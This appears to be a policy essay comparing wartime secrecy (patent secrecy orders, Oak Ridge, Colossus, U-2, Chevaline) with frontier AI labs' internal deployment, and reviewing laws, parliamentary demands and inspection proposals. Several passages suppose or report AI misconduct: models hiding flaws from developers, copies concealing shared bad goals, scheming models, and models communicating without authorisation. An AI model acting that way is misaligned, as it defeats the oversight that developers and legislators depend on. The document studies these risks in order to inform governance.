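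Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used wartime records to identify 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents would have cited these more often anyway, so simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead. Gross instead used the differences in time spent secret that the mass release created. An invention that entered secrecy in 1940 could stay there for five years, while one from 1945 came out within months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the early secret patents did worse relative to them.

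Longer secrecy reduced later citations, but only for applicants without government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left open. Their secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, as one would expect of more important inventions. The difference of 13 points is the estimated effect of the 1940 patents' longer secrecy. The effect came mainly from fewer citations in patents filed three or four years after the original, and then it faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

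Companies also moved away from fields where they had received secrecy orders. The table shows how much less likely a company was to patent in a field after the war if all its wartime applications there had become secret than if almost none had.

| Companies that had patented in the field before the war | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
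| Without government research contracts | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| With government research contracts | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |

The orders did keep the inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in other patents and in books until 1945. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy. Gross warns that the total effect on American invention may have been small. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, though no clean comparison group shows how they would have grown without the orders.

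A closed AI lab is more like the government contractors than the small companies. It chooses what to withhold, and it can use a hidden method in its own research immediately. It loses any improvements outsiders would have made, but it can still read what others publish. That advantage shrinks if every lab stops publishing. Gross suggests that established firms may even gain from secrecy, because it stops competitors from building on their work.

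### Paying for the same work twice

Secrecy between allies can waste the effort of both. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) describes Madame X, a machine Bell Laboratories built for the US Army to attack the German cipher Enigma. It cost a million dollars and accomplished little. Bell had excellent engineers, but the British refused to share their codebreaking methods while Bell was designing the machine, and the Army never found methods that suited it. After Britain agreed to share its Enigma secrets, NCR built 121 machines that worked well against the same cipher. The two projects differed in other ways too, but Madame X was of little use to the Army without suitable codebreaking methods.

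AI labs are rivals, so a lab that keeps its results secret often benefits when other labs have to repeat its work. Suppose two labs each plan the same hundred experiments, at $10 million per experiment. If they split the list and share the results, each spends $500 million instead of $1 billion. If only one shares, it saves nothing and its rival saves $500 million. Each lab therefore has a reason to withhold its results, even though both would be better off sharing.

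Safety research is a partial exception. If one lab finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its developers, it benefits when its rivals use the method too, because a serious accident at any lab could bring restrictions on all of them. But a detailed account of a safety method may also reveal how the lab trains its models, and a lab that fears this may keep the method secret.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

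Most workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, did not know what they were making. The physicist Richard Feynman, then a junior group leader at Los Alamos, later described how dangerous this had become (*Los Alamos From Below*). Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep information from Los Alamos in one place. When Segrè went, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

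In a chain reaction, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, and water slows them down. A bare lump of the metal has to weigh tens of kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but about 800 grams can be enough in water. A chain reaction at the plant could have killed anyone nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not have caused an atomic explosion.

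Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, one group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes just across the wall in the next room.

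The remedies were simple. The staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes farther apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, in words Oppenheimer had supplied, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff fully understood the problem. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount build up.

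Feynman told this story himself, long afterwards, and it flatters him, but the hazard was real. Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* records that the site already had two facilities for chain-reaction experiments when it completed a third in 1950. Even staff who knew the rules could have an accident. In June 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers.

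Secrecy also slowed work inside Los Alamos. Young Army technicians there used punched-card machines to calculate how the bomb would explode, but nobody had told them what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the pace. Feynman had also just replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, so the explanation may not account for all of the speedup. But he credits the technicians with inventing several of the new methods, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the calculations were for.

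### Who checks a closed lab

A visitor found the danger at Oak Ridge because the visitor had information the staff lacked. More staff would not have found it, because they would have lacked the same information. Outside checking has already been useful at AI labs for a similar reason. METR found flaws in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees that the company's own staff had not fixed before publishing their risk report.

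The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that much more serious errors will go unnoticed. It estimates that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and expects labs to hide the most important ones for longer. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful models were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

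A small group working in secret can get an important question right. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. A few of them did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. But they could calculate the answer from known physics. AI Futures Project points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training, or a reliable way to measure them afterwards. Unlike uranium, a flawed model might also try to stop its developers from finding the flaw.

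The essay proposes that labs publish the abilities of their internal models once these pass a certain level, along with the argument that the models are safe. It also proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a lab uses internally. The labs have done part of this. Anthropic publishes risk reports and let METR examine its internal data, but METR is a small team and had no access to the unreleased models, so this falls far short of the outside access the essay proposes.

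### Ten machines nobody could mention

Colossus, a codebreaking machine at Bletchley Park, is the usual example of credit and industrial advantage lost to secrecy. The German army sent its most important messages by teleprinter and scrambled them with a machine that had twelve wheels. To read a message, the codebreakers had to find each wheel's starting position. Five of the wheels had about 22 million possible combinations of starting positions. The mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to begin with two of them, which had 1,271 combinations. For each combination, the codebreakers compared the wheels' output with the message and counted a certain kind of coincidence. The combination with the highest count was probably the right one.

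Tommy Flowers and his colleagues built Colossus to do the counting, at the Post Office's research station at Dollis Hill in London. It read the message from a loop of paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and generated the wheels' output electronically. For a message of 5,000 characters, all 1,271 passes would take about 21 minutes. Later models tried five starting positions at once, which cut this to about four minutes. The first Colossus reached Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944. By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each of the older machines. People and other equipment still had to do the rest of the decryption.

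Britain had ten Colossus machines by the end of the war. The philosopher Jack Copeland has written that they were then "smashed to pieces", and that if the public had been given them in 1945, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. Haigh and Priestley reject both claims. The mathematician Max Newman, whose section used the machines, planned their disposal carefully. Bletchley Park kept two machines whole and broke down the other eight, saving their counters and tape readers. Its successor, GCHQ, adapted the surviving machines for other work, and the last one was probably in use until about 1961. The BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* reports that officials also had design documents burnt or otherwise destroyed.

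The government released photographs of Colossus in October 1975, nearly 32 years after the first machine arrived. Forces News' *GCHQ releases never-before-seen images of code-breaking computer that helped win WW2* is therefore wrong to say that its existence stayed secret until the early 2000s, though much of the detail did. Much of the Colossus material in the National Archives was still classified in January 2024, according to The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*.

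British computing probably lost less to secrecy than Copeland suggests, because Colossus was not a general-purpose computer. Its users could change what it counted, but not the basic sequence of steps it followed. Counting was the only arithmetic it could do (Haigh and Priestley, *Colossus and Programmability*), so scientists could not have used it for ordinary calculations without a major redesign. Colossus did show that a machine with well over a thousand electronic valves could work, but the Americans showed this publicly in February 1946 with a much larger computer, ENIAC. Postwar secrecy therefore delayed this news by less than a year.

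The people also took their experience with them. The Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust notes that Newman moved to Manchester University, where he and colleagues developed the first computer to store its own program, and that Alan Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory to design another. British companies sold machines based on both projects. Britain was therefore still near the front of computing in the late 1940s, and what happened afterwards must help explain how it lost the industry. The historian Marie Hicks blames the decision to push women out of the field, according to a blog by the chip-design company Cadence. American manufacturers also had a larger home market and more military orders.

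Secrecy did deny the Colossus builders credit. For three decades they could not claim their best work, while ENIAC became famous as the first electronic computer. In 1977 one of the engineers, Allen Coombs, hoped that managers who had lost staff and laboratory space to the project would take comfort in finally learning why. Britain also lost some knowledge of what it had done. The computer scientist Brian Randell, who uncovered much of the story in the 1970s, told the BBC that he "got to know more about it than they did", because each member of the wartime staff had known only a part.

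### Credit and trust at an AI lab

GCHQ also gave up public credit for discovering public-key cryptography. A frontier lab can avoid much of this loss by announcing what its models can do while hiding how it made them. Its researchers then benefit from the lab's reputation, even if nobody outside knows which idea was theirs. They also own shares, which Flowers did not. Some researchers probably turn down jobs at labs where they couldn't publish, but outsiders have no good figures on how many. The labs have kept hiring, and most of Anthropic's employees stay for at least two years, so the loss of these recruits does not seem crippling.

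Secrecy makes trust harder to keep. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic why it had redacted so much. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

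In the same letter, White mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To write such a law, and even more to enforce it, legislators would need to know how fast a lab is moving. A company that withholds those figures may still sincerely want the law, but it gives suspicious legislators a reason to doubt that it does.

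### The case for closure

White justifies the redactions by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". The second reason is also a safety concern, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, telling every other lab how to achieve it is dangerous too. A published method would reach careful and careless developers alike, and the company could not take it back. Gross's results also suggest that secrecy can work. The wartime orders kept technical ideas out of public view for years, and the harm to the country as a whole may have been modest.

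Both of Anthropic's reasons favour the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. AI Futures Project lists further motives that a lab might not admit to, such as fear of a public backlash or of being shut down. The essay's author used to oppose openness because it would intensify the race between developers, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. The author also expects the Chinese government to learn what American labs are doing through spying, so secrecy would mainly keep that information from the American public. This is plausible for a lab's general progress but less so for a particular training method.

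A lab could compromise by publishing results but not methods. A dated series of test scores for internal models would show how fast the lab was improving without revealing its training recipe. But the redacted parts of METR's report included bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. These details help outsiders check the conclusion but could also help a competitor decide what to work on. A lab has to either withhold such information or trust a limited number of outsiders to keep it confidential.

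### When the costs matter less

A lab may accept large drawbacks if secrecy protects a lead that compounds. In the simple model of a compounding lead, a four-month lead shrank to 3.1 months after a year when each month of lead gave the leader 0.08 of extra speed and rivals closed a tenth of the gap each month. If secrecy halves the rate at which rivals close the gap but also reduces the leader's extra speed by a tenth, the lead grows to 5.2 months instead. It would still grow slightly if secrecy reduced the extra speed by a third.

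Secrecy also tends to harm those who keep it only after a delay. In Gross's study, the missing inventions were ones that would have come three or four years later. A lab that expects AI to transform its research within a year may not care about its reputation with future recruits or what outsiders would have contributed years later.

Automation could make recruits less important. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a planned censored search engine for China. Google let the Maven contract lapse and later abandoned Dragonfly. AI Futures Project expects that a lab with very capable AI could run secret research with far fewer people than those projects needed. The lab wouldn't have to offer AI agents publications or shares, and it could tell thousands of them what the work is for. With enough computing,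 the agents could also test many of the follow-on ideas that outsiders would otherwise have explored.

AI agents are a weaker check than outside reviewers. Thousands of copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, much as the staff at Oak Ridge all lacked the same safety information. If the flaw is in the model's goals, the copies share it and can't be relied on to report it. The lab may also escape most of the harm from such a mistake. An accident at Oak Ridge would have interrupted the Army's own uranium supply, whereas a dangerous AI model could do most of its damage to people who never knew it existed.

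## Programs known to rivals but hidden from the public and legislators

Although governments usually justify secrecy by citing an enemy, several famous secrets reached the enemy early, while most legislators, the public and sometimes senior ministers at home found out much later. If an AI speed-up followed the same course, a rival could prepare for it while the people with the authority to regulate the lab did not know it was happening.

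### Why the rival finds out first

A rival tries to uncover secret programs by paying agents and building radar, and it accepts that some of its people will go to prison. Legislators have no spies and few technical staff, so they mostly depend on being told about such programs. They can often demand documents, but only if they know which ones to ask for.

Legislators also tend to stop investigating when asked. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator, chaired a committee that looked for waste in war spending and became curious about a huge plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman that the plant belonged to a secret project and asked the committee to leave it alone. The committee agreed, whereas a Soviet agent who had learned of the plant would have kept investigating.

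When a government discloses a secret program to its public, its rivals find out too, because they read the same newspapers. A rival that discovers the program by spying keeps quiet about it, so the public still doesn't know.

Those who run a program may also have more to fear at home than from rivals. Congress, unlike the Soviet Union, could cut off the Manhattan Project's money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt that if the project failed after costing nearly $2 billion, a relentless investigation would follow.

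Secret programs hidden from the public and legislators are not always known to rivals. Bletchley Park's success, for example, stayed hidden from both Germany and the British public. The four cases below were chosen because they fit or nearly fit the pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

### Four secrets

Soviet intelligence had a British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb by October 1941 and later obtained the American design. When Truman became vice president in January 1945, he knew little more than that a plant in Washington State had something to do with a secret weapon. Stimson mentioned a powerful new explosive to him on the evening of 12 April, after Roosevelt died. On 25 April, three and a half years after the British report reached Moscow, Stimson and General Groves explained the project to Truman in full. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July that the United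 States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed almost no curiosity. The American public learned of the bomb on 6 August.

Clement Attlee had also known almost nothing about the bomb as Britain's deputy prime minister during the war, but he was just as secretive as prime minister. On 8 January 1947 he and five other ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. They met as a special committee, without the two ministers who had objected to the cost of atomic work, and the full cabinet did not discuss the decision. Parliament heard about it sixteen months later, when the defence minister told a questioner that Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, and refused to add anything. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was astonished to find that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without Parliament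 realising.

The Soviet government probably knew of Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb before Parliament did. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed the Los Alamos design to the Soviets, had moved to Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and was advising on the British bomb. He resumed meetings with a Soviet handler in September 1947, but it is less certain exactly when Moscow learned of the decision.

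Soviet radar picked up the U-2 on its first flights over the country, in July 1956, and the Soviet government protested within a week. The American government replied that no American military plane could have been there. This was literally true, because the U-2 belonged to the CIA and its pilots had left the Air Force. According to the CIA's history of the program, the agency's director briefed four members of Congress, and no others were officially told for four years. About two dozen flights over the Soviet Union followed before the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. The American government then said that a weather plane had gone astray. Nikita Khrushchev let the story circulate for a few days before announcing that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody.

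Chevaline was a British upgrade to the Polaris missiles carried by submarines. The Soviet Union had built a missile defence around Moscow, so British engineers replaced one of each missile's three warheads with decoys to confuse it. Work began under a Conservative government in the early 1970s and continued under Labour, and only a handful of ministers knew about it. Francis Pym, the Conservative defence secretary, revealed the project to Parliament on 24 January 1980 and put its cost at about £1 billion. An early estimate had been about £175 million, which inflation alone would have raised to about £540 million. The rest was overrun that Parliament had no chance to question.

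| Program | When the rival knew | Who knew at home | When the legislature and public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | From October 1941 | Seven members of Congress by mid-1944, a few more in 1945 | August 1945 |
| British bomb | Perhaps late 1947 | Six ministers and some officials | May 1948, in one sentence |
| U-2 flights | July 1956 | Four members of Congress | May 1960 |
| Chevaline | Unclear | A handful of ministers | January 1980 |

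Chevaline, a British missile upgrade, fits this category least well because there is no good public evidence of what Moscow concluded about it. Soviet ships often watched missile tests off Florida, where Britain tested the upgrade, so Moscow may have noticed something. American officials and contractors certainly knew about the project years before British MPs did.

### Was the secrecy aimed at the enemy?

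The usual defence of this secrecy is that informing a legislature would also inform the enemy. Whether that defence holds depends on whether the enemy would have learned anything new.

The argument for hiding a program from the public and legislators to keep it from rivals is strongest for the atomic bomb. Germany and Japan did not know about the project, and Leslie Groves, who directed it, did not know how much the Soviets had stolen. A speech in Congress could have alerted Germany and Japan. But this argument doesn't explain why Truman wasn't told while he was vice president, since he could have known without Germany finding out.

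Keeping information from rivals cannot justify the secrecy around the U-2, because the Soviets were tracking the planes on radar. *Secret Wars* (2018), by political scientist Austin Carson, makes a better case for secrecy by arguing that rival governments sometimes hide the same thing from their publics because publicity would force them to respond. During the Korean War, American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones and kept quiet about it. Khrushchev did not want to reveal that he could not stop foreign planes from crossing the Soviet Union. When the flights became public, a summit in Paris collapsed within weeks. The secrecy may have kept the peace for a while, but it did so by keeping the American public uninformed, and this argument does not justify excluding so many legislators from closed briefings.

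Chevaline's design was worth protecting, since Soviet engineers who knew how the decoys worked might have learned to ignore them. But an earlier minister could have disclosed the project's existence and cost while keeping the decoys secret, as Pym later did. Secrecy even worked against Chevaline's purpose, because a weapon deters only an enemy who believes in it. Labour ministers had a stronger domestic motive for secrecy. Their party's October 1974 manifesto had renounced a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons, and many party members would have seen Chevaline as a broken promise. Attlee was franker about the secrecy of the 1947 decision, later saying that he had not trusted some of his own ministers with such secrets.

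Fear of the enemy justified hiding designs for much longer than it justified hiding a program's costs or existence. An AI lab that published its results but not its methods would be making the same distinction.

### Kokotajlo's case that AI fits

In the AI Futures Project essay against training AGI in secret, Daniel Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans on every cognitive task. He expects the first lab that builds it to automate its research in secret for months. He also expects Chinese spies to find out while the American public and most of Congress remain unaware. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which he says Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

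His most original argument is that even lab leaders with bad intentions, who wanted to hide their work from everyone who might stop it, would have a reason to tell the White House. If they hid it from the president, a whistleblower could alarm the government into shutting them down. If they told the president first and asked for help protecting the technology from China, the president would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak. So the few people in charge would also decide what the AI was for and whom it should obey.

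Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise publicly never to accelerate AI in secret. He also wants employees to be free to criticise their lab's safety case, its argument that its AI is safe, without clearing their comments first. He thinks publishing test scores and safety arguments would do less harm than labs claim, because the most dangerous foreign rival will already know most of them. He is more confident about the danger than about his remedies, and he accepts that AGI might be impossible to hide if training it required learning from millions of customers.

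### Where AI fits the pattern less well

Labs publish far more than the old programs did. Nobody invited outsiders to measure the Manhattan Project's progress and publish an estimate, whereas Anthropic let METR do so. But the public got the estimate without most of the evidence for it, and the disclosure depended on Anthropic's willingness. Kokotajlo's prediction also concerns AGI, which no lab had announced by then, so one company's openness at a factor of 2 doesn't refute it.

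A lab's rivals also include other companies. The Soviet state could recruit physicists as spies and run them for years, but an American lab that tried this on a competitor would risk prosecution. Competitors learn from departing staff and published results, but may well not know what is in a redacted report. If so, the redactions keep information from at least some rivals, and the argument that secrecy does this, which failed for the U-2, is stronger here. It is strongest as a reason not to publish training methods.

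There is no public evidence that China's government has seen any lab's internal estimates of how much AI is speeding up its work. It may have, but outsiders couldn't tell a successful theft from a failed one. The idea that a rival knows what legislators don't is therefore still a forecast in the case of AI, although legislators' lack of information has already led to an argument in London.

### Anthropic and the House of Commons

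The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence on AI safety on 13 October 2026. It heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their warnings to representatives of four AI companies, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak controls on internal deployment and no legal power to obtain access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent, and the committee warns that this doesn't guarantee access to a new model or disclosure of an incident. Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review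 amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

On 27 November Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to Anthropic asking for METR's full report on its research. The company had a week to hand it over or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White refused on the day of the deadline, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers, but did not address each redaction. White also presented METR's visit as evidence of openness, since Anthropic had arranged for an independent organisation to study its data.

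Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that Anthropic itself had called the findings serious. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced fears that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

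Byrne has the stronger argument so far. Both of White's reasons are reasons not to publish, and the letter does not explain why eleven MPs could not read in confidence what METR's staff had read. Anthropic could still argue that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians are worse at keeping secrets than evaluators whose future access depends on keeping them.

In 2018, another Commons committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. When Ted Kramer, whose software company was suing Facebook, visited London with copies, the committee ordered him to hand them over and sent an official to his hotel. He complied, and within two weeks the committee had published about 250 pages. MPs can therefore obtain a company's papers if someone brings them into the UK. But a company that saw this might want more than a letter promising confidentiality,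 although the 2018 committee had made Facebook no such promise.

### What the law makes labs report

The committee had to ask because no British law required Anthropic to tell it anything. American states and the European Union do have reporting rules, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how these applied to internal deployment as of January 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the detailed report that a lab must publish when it releases a model does not cover one it keeps to itself. For internal use, both laws separately require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from its internal models, including the risk that a model escapes human oversight. The developer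 must review those assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, a word neither law defines. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the assessments every quarter.

The states differ more on incidents. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register every two years. Its law lacks California's protection for employees who work on critical safety risks and report concerns.

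The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, which can be read to include internal deployment in the EU. A voluntary code of practice details how companies can comply with the Act for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must give regulators a detailed report on each such model, but only once they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only internally, regulators will mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety process and notices of serious incidents. A provision of the Act may treat building a model into an internal tool as placing it on the market, but nobody has tested this in court.

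| Rules | What they require about internal use | Who receives it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | State emergency services office | The general framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; registration | An office in the state's financial regulator | The general framework |
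| EU code of practice | Safety framework; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | At most a summary of the framework |

Suppose a lab in California starts using an internal model in January that triples its pace of research. Its next quarterly summary covers catastrophic risk, which the lab may honestly consider low, and the lab need not mention the faster pace. The speed-up also does not count as a reportable incident. By the end of the quarter, the lab has made nine months of ordinary progress, and the state cannot check the summary because neither law includes independent verification or requires the underlying data. Californian officials may, but need not, pass such reports to the legislature. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing rules either cover automated AI research poorly or fail to specify what labs should measure.

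Kwon and Casper also write that regulators often need information to establish that a law covers a company, but can't demand that information until they have shown that the law applies. This matters less for Anthropic or OpenAI, which are widely known to be frontier labs, than for a small company with no product. But even at a well-known lab, officials can't request an internal model's test results if they don't know the model exists.

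Congress has not filled the gap. A 2025 Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but its main penalty applies only when the developer releases a system to others. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of those bills had reached a vote of the full House.

The White House has relied on agreements instead. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September it added another order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).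 The accord is not binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

These arrangements confirm part of Kokotajlo's forecast, since the executive branch now has a closer relationship with the labs than Congress does. But the orders and the accord are public, and officials learn nothing from a pre-release review about a model that a lab never intends to release.

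### Apollo Research's proposals

Stix and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2025. Their report for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts. They found that "deploy" could usually be read broadly enough to include use inside a company. The state laws that followed ruled out that reading by defining the word as giving access to third parties, and covered internal use through the weaker duties described above.

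The report describes two dangers of unsupervised internal deployment. A lab might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to help build its successors. Or a company might gain so much power from an internal intelligence explosion, unnoticed by outsiders, that democratic institutions could no longer restrain it. In other dangerous industries, regulation begins before anything is sold. An American laboratory must register with the government to keep anthrax bacteria, for example, even if it never sells anything.

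Stix and colleagues recommend that labs test models for scheming before using them internally and limit which employees can use the most capable ones. A board would decide whether each internal deployment should go ahead, and a standing team would monitor it. Before deployment, the lab would also give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a document describing the model's abilities and safety measures. In return, the government might help with security or access to energy. This would close much of the gap between what labs and officials know, but agencies that receive a confidential document need not show it to legislators. On its own, the proposal could repeat the situation of 1956, when the executive branch knew everything about the U-2 but Congress knew almost nothing about it.

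### Closed briefings

Byrne asked for a confidential copy, which is a form of closed briefing, and such briefings have a mixed record. The members of Congress who knew about the bomb and the U-2 had no staff who could check what they heard, and mostly helped protect the programs. In the 1970s, after a series of intelligence scandals, Congress created permanent committees with cleared staff. A 1980 law then required the agencies to keep the committees informed, but let the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders.

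The Bush administration briefed a similarly small circle on its warrantless surveillance program, which began in October 2001. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of those briefed, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff, and felt unable to evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe. The public learned of the program from The New York Times in December 2005.

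Legislators did better with a secret satellite program, reportedly for a stealthy satellite whose expected cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The Senate intelligence committee had staff who could examine the program, and it tried to cancel the funding, but other members of Congress kept funding it. In December 2004 Senator Rockefeller complained on the Senate floor about a wasteful program that he could not name, and in 2007 the director of national intelligence reportedly cancelled it. The committee had found the problem in secret, but acting on it took years and a public hint.

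Legislators briefed on AI acceleration would need expert help even more. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still could not settle on one interpretation of the evidence. Eleven MPs given an afternoon with an unredacted report would be in Rockefeller's position unless they could bring in someone qualified, perhaps from the AI Security Institute.

Legislators do no better when they ask questions by letter. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar asks again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in Anthropic's test environments before 23 July, a question Anthropic's first reply had not answered. The letter notes that a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had passed on how serious it was. If Anthropic's staff had missed something in the same way, an honest reply might not have revealed it.

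### Inspectors who stay

Resident inspectors can observe a company's work without waiting for the company to report it. Chan and colleagues suggest embedding auditors or government evaluators in some AI companies, and cite the American regulators of nuclear power and national banks as models. Both regulators have had inspectors on site for decades, but those inspectors have still missed problems they were in a position to see.

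The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick. Signs of the leak had been visible for years. The operator later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information, and agreed to pay $28 million. In 2012 a London office of JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on complex trades. The bank had left the positions out of its reports to its regulator, which had around 65 examiners at the company. Senate investigators found that the regulator learned the positions' size from the newspapers.

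Arms control offers a more encouraging precedent. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. They measured and sometimes X-rayed large containers leaving the gate to make sure none held a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to reveal how its permitted missiles worked. The arrangement succeeded because an SS-20 was large and had known dimensions, and the inspectors could watch the only exit it would fit through.

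Inspectors cannot measure an acceleration factor at a factory gate. At an AI lab, they would work more like bank examiners, reviewing records produced mostly by the company itself. They would still have a great advantage over outsiders if they could see which internal models exist, when staff began using each one, and how each scored on tests the inspectors chose. A lab that gave false answers would also have to keep its story consistent with people who were in the building every day.

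The American labs have agreed to a smaller first step. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors hired by a company can be good at finding mistakes, but they depend on the company for their fees, and a nonbinding accord gives them little protection if they annoy the company.

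Three bills before Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Two would leave testing to independent organisations. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require people to stay involved in the research. However, most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. At an acceleration factor of 2, a lab would make three years of ordinary progress in that time.

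If evaluators reported only to the Commerce Department, Congress would depend on what the department chose to pass on. A bill could avoid this by requiring evaluators to send the same figures to the relevant committees at the same time, and by giving those committees staff who can interpret the figures.
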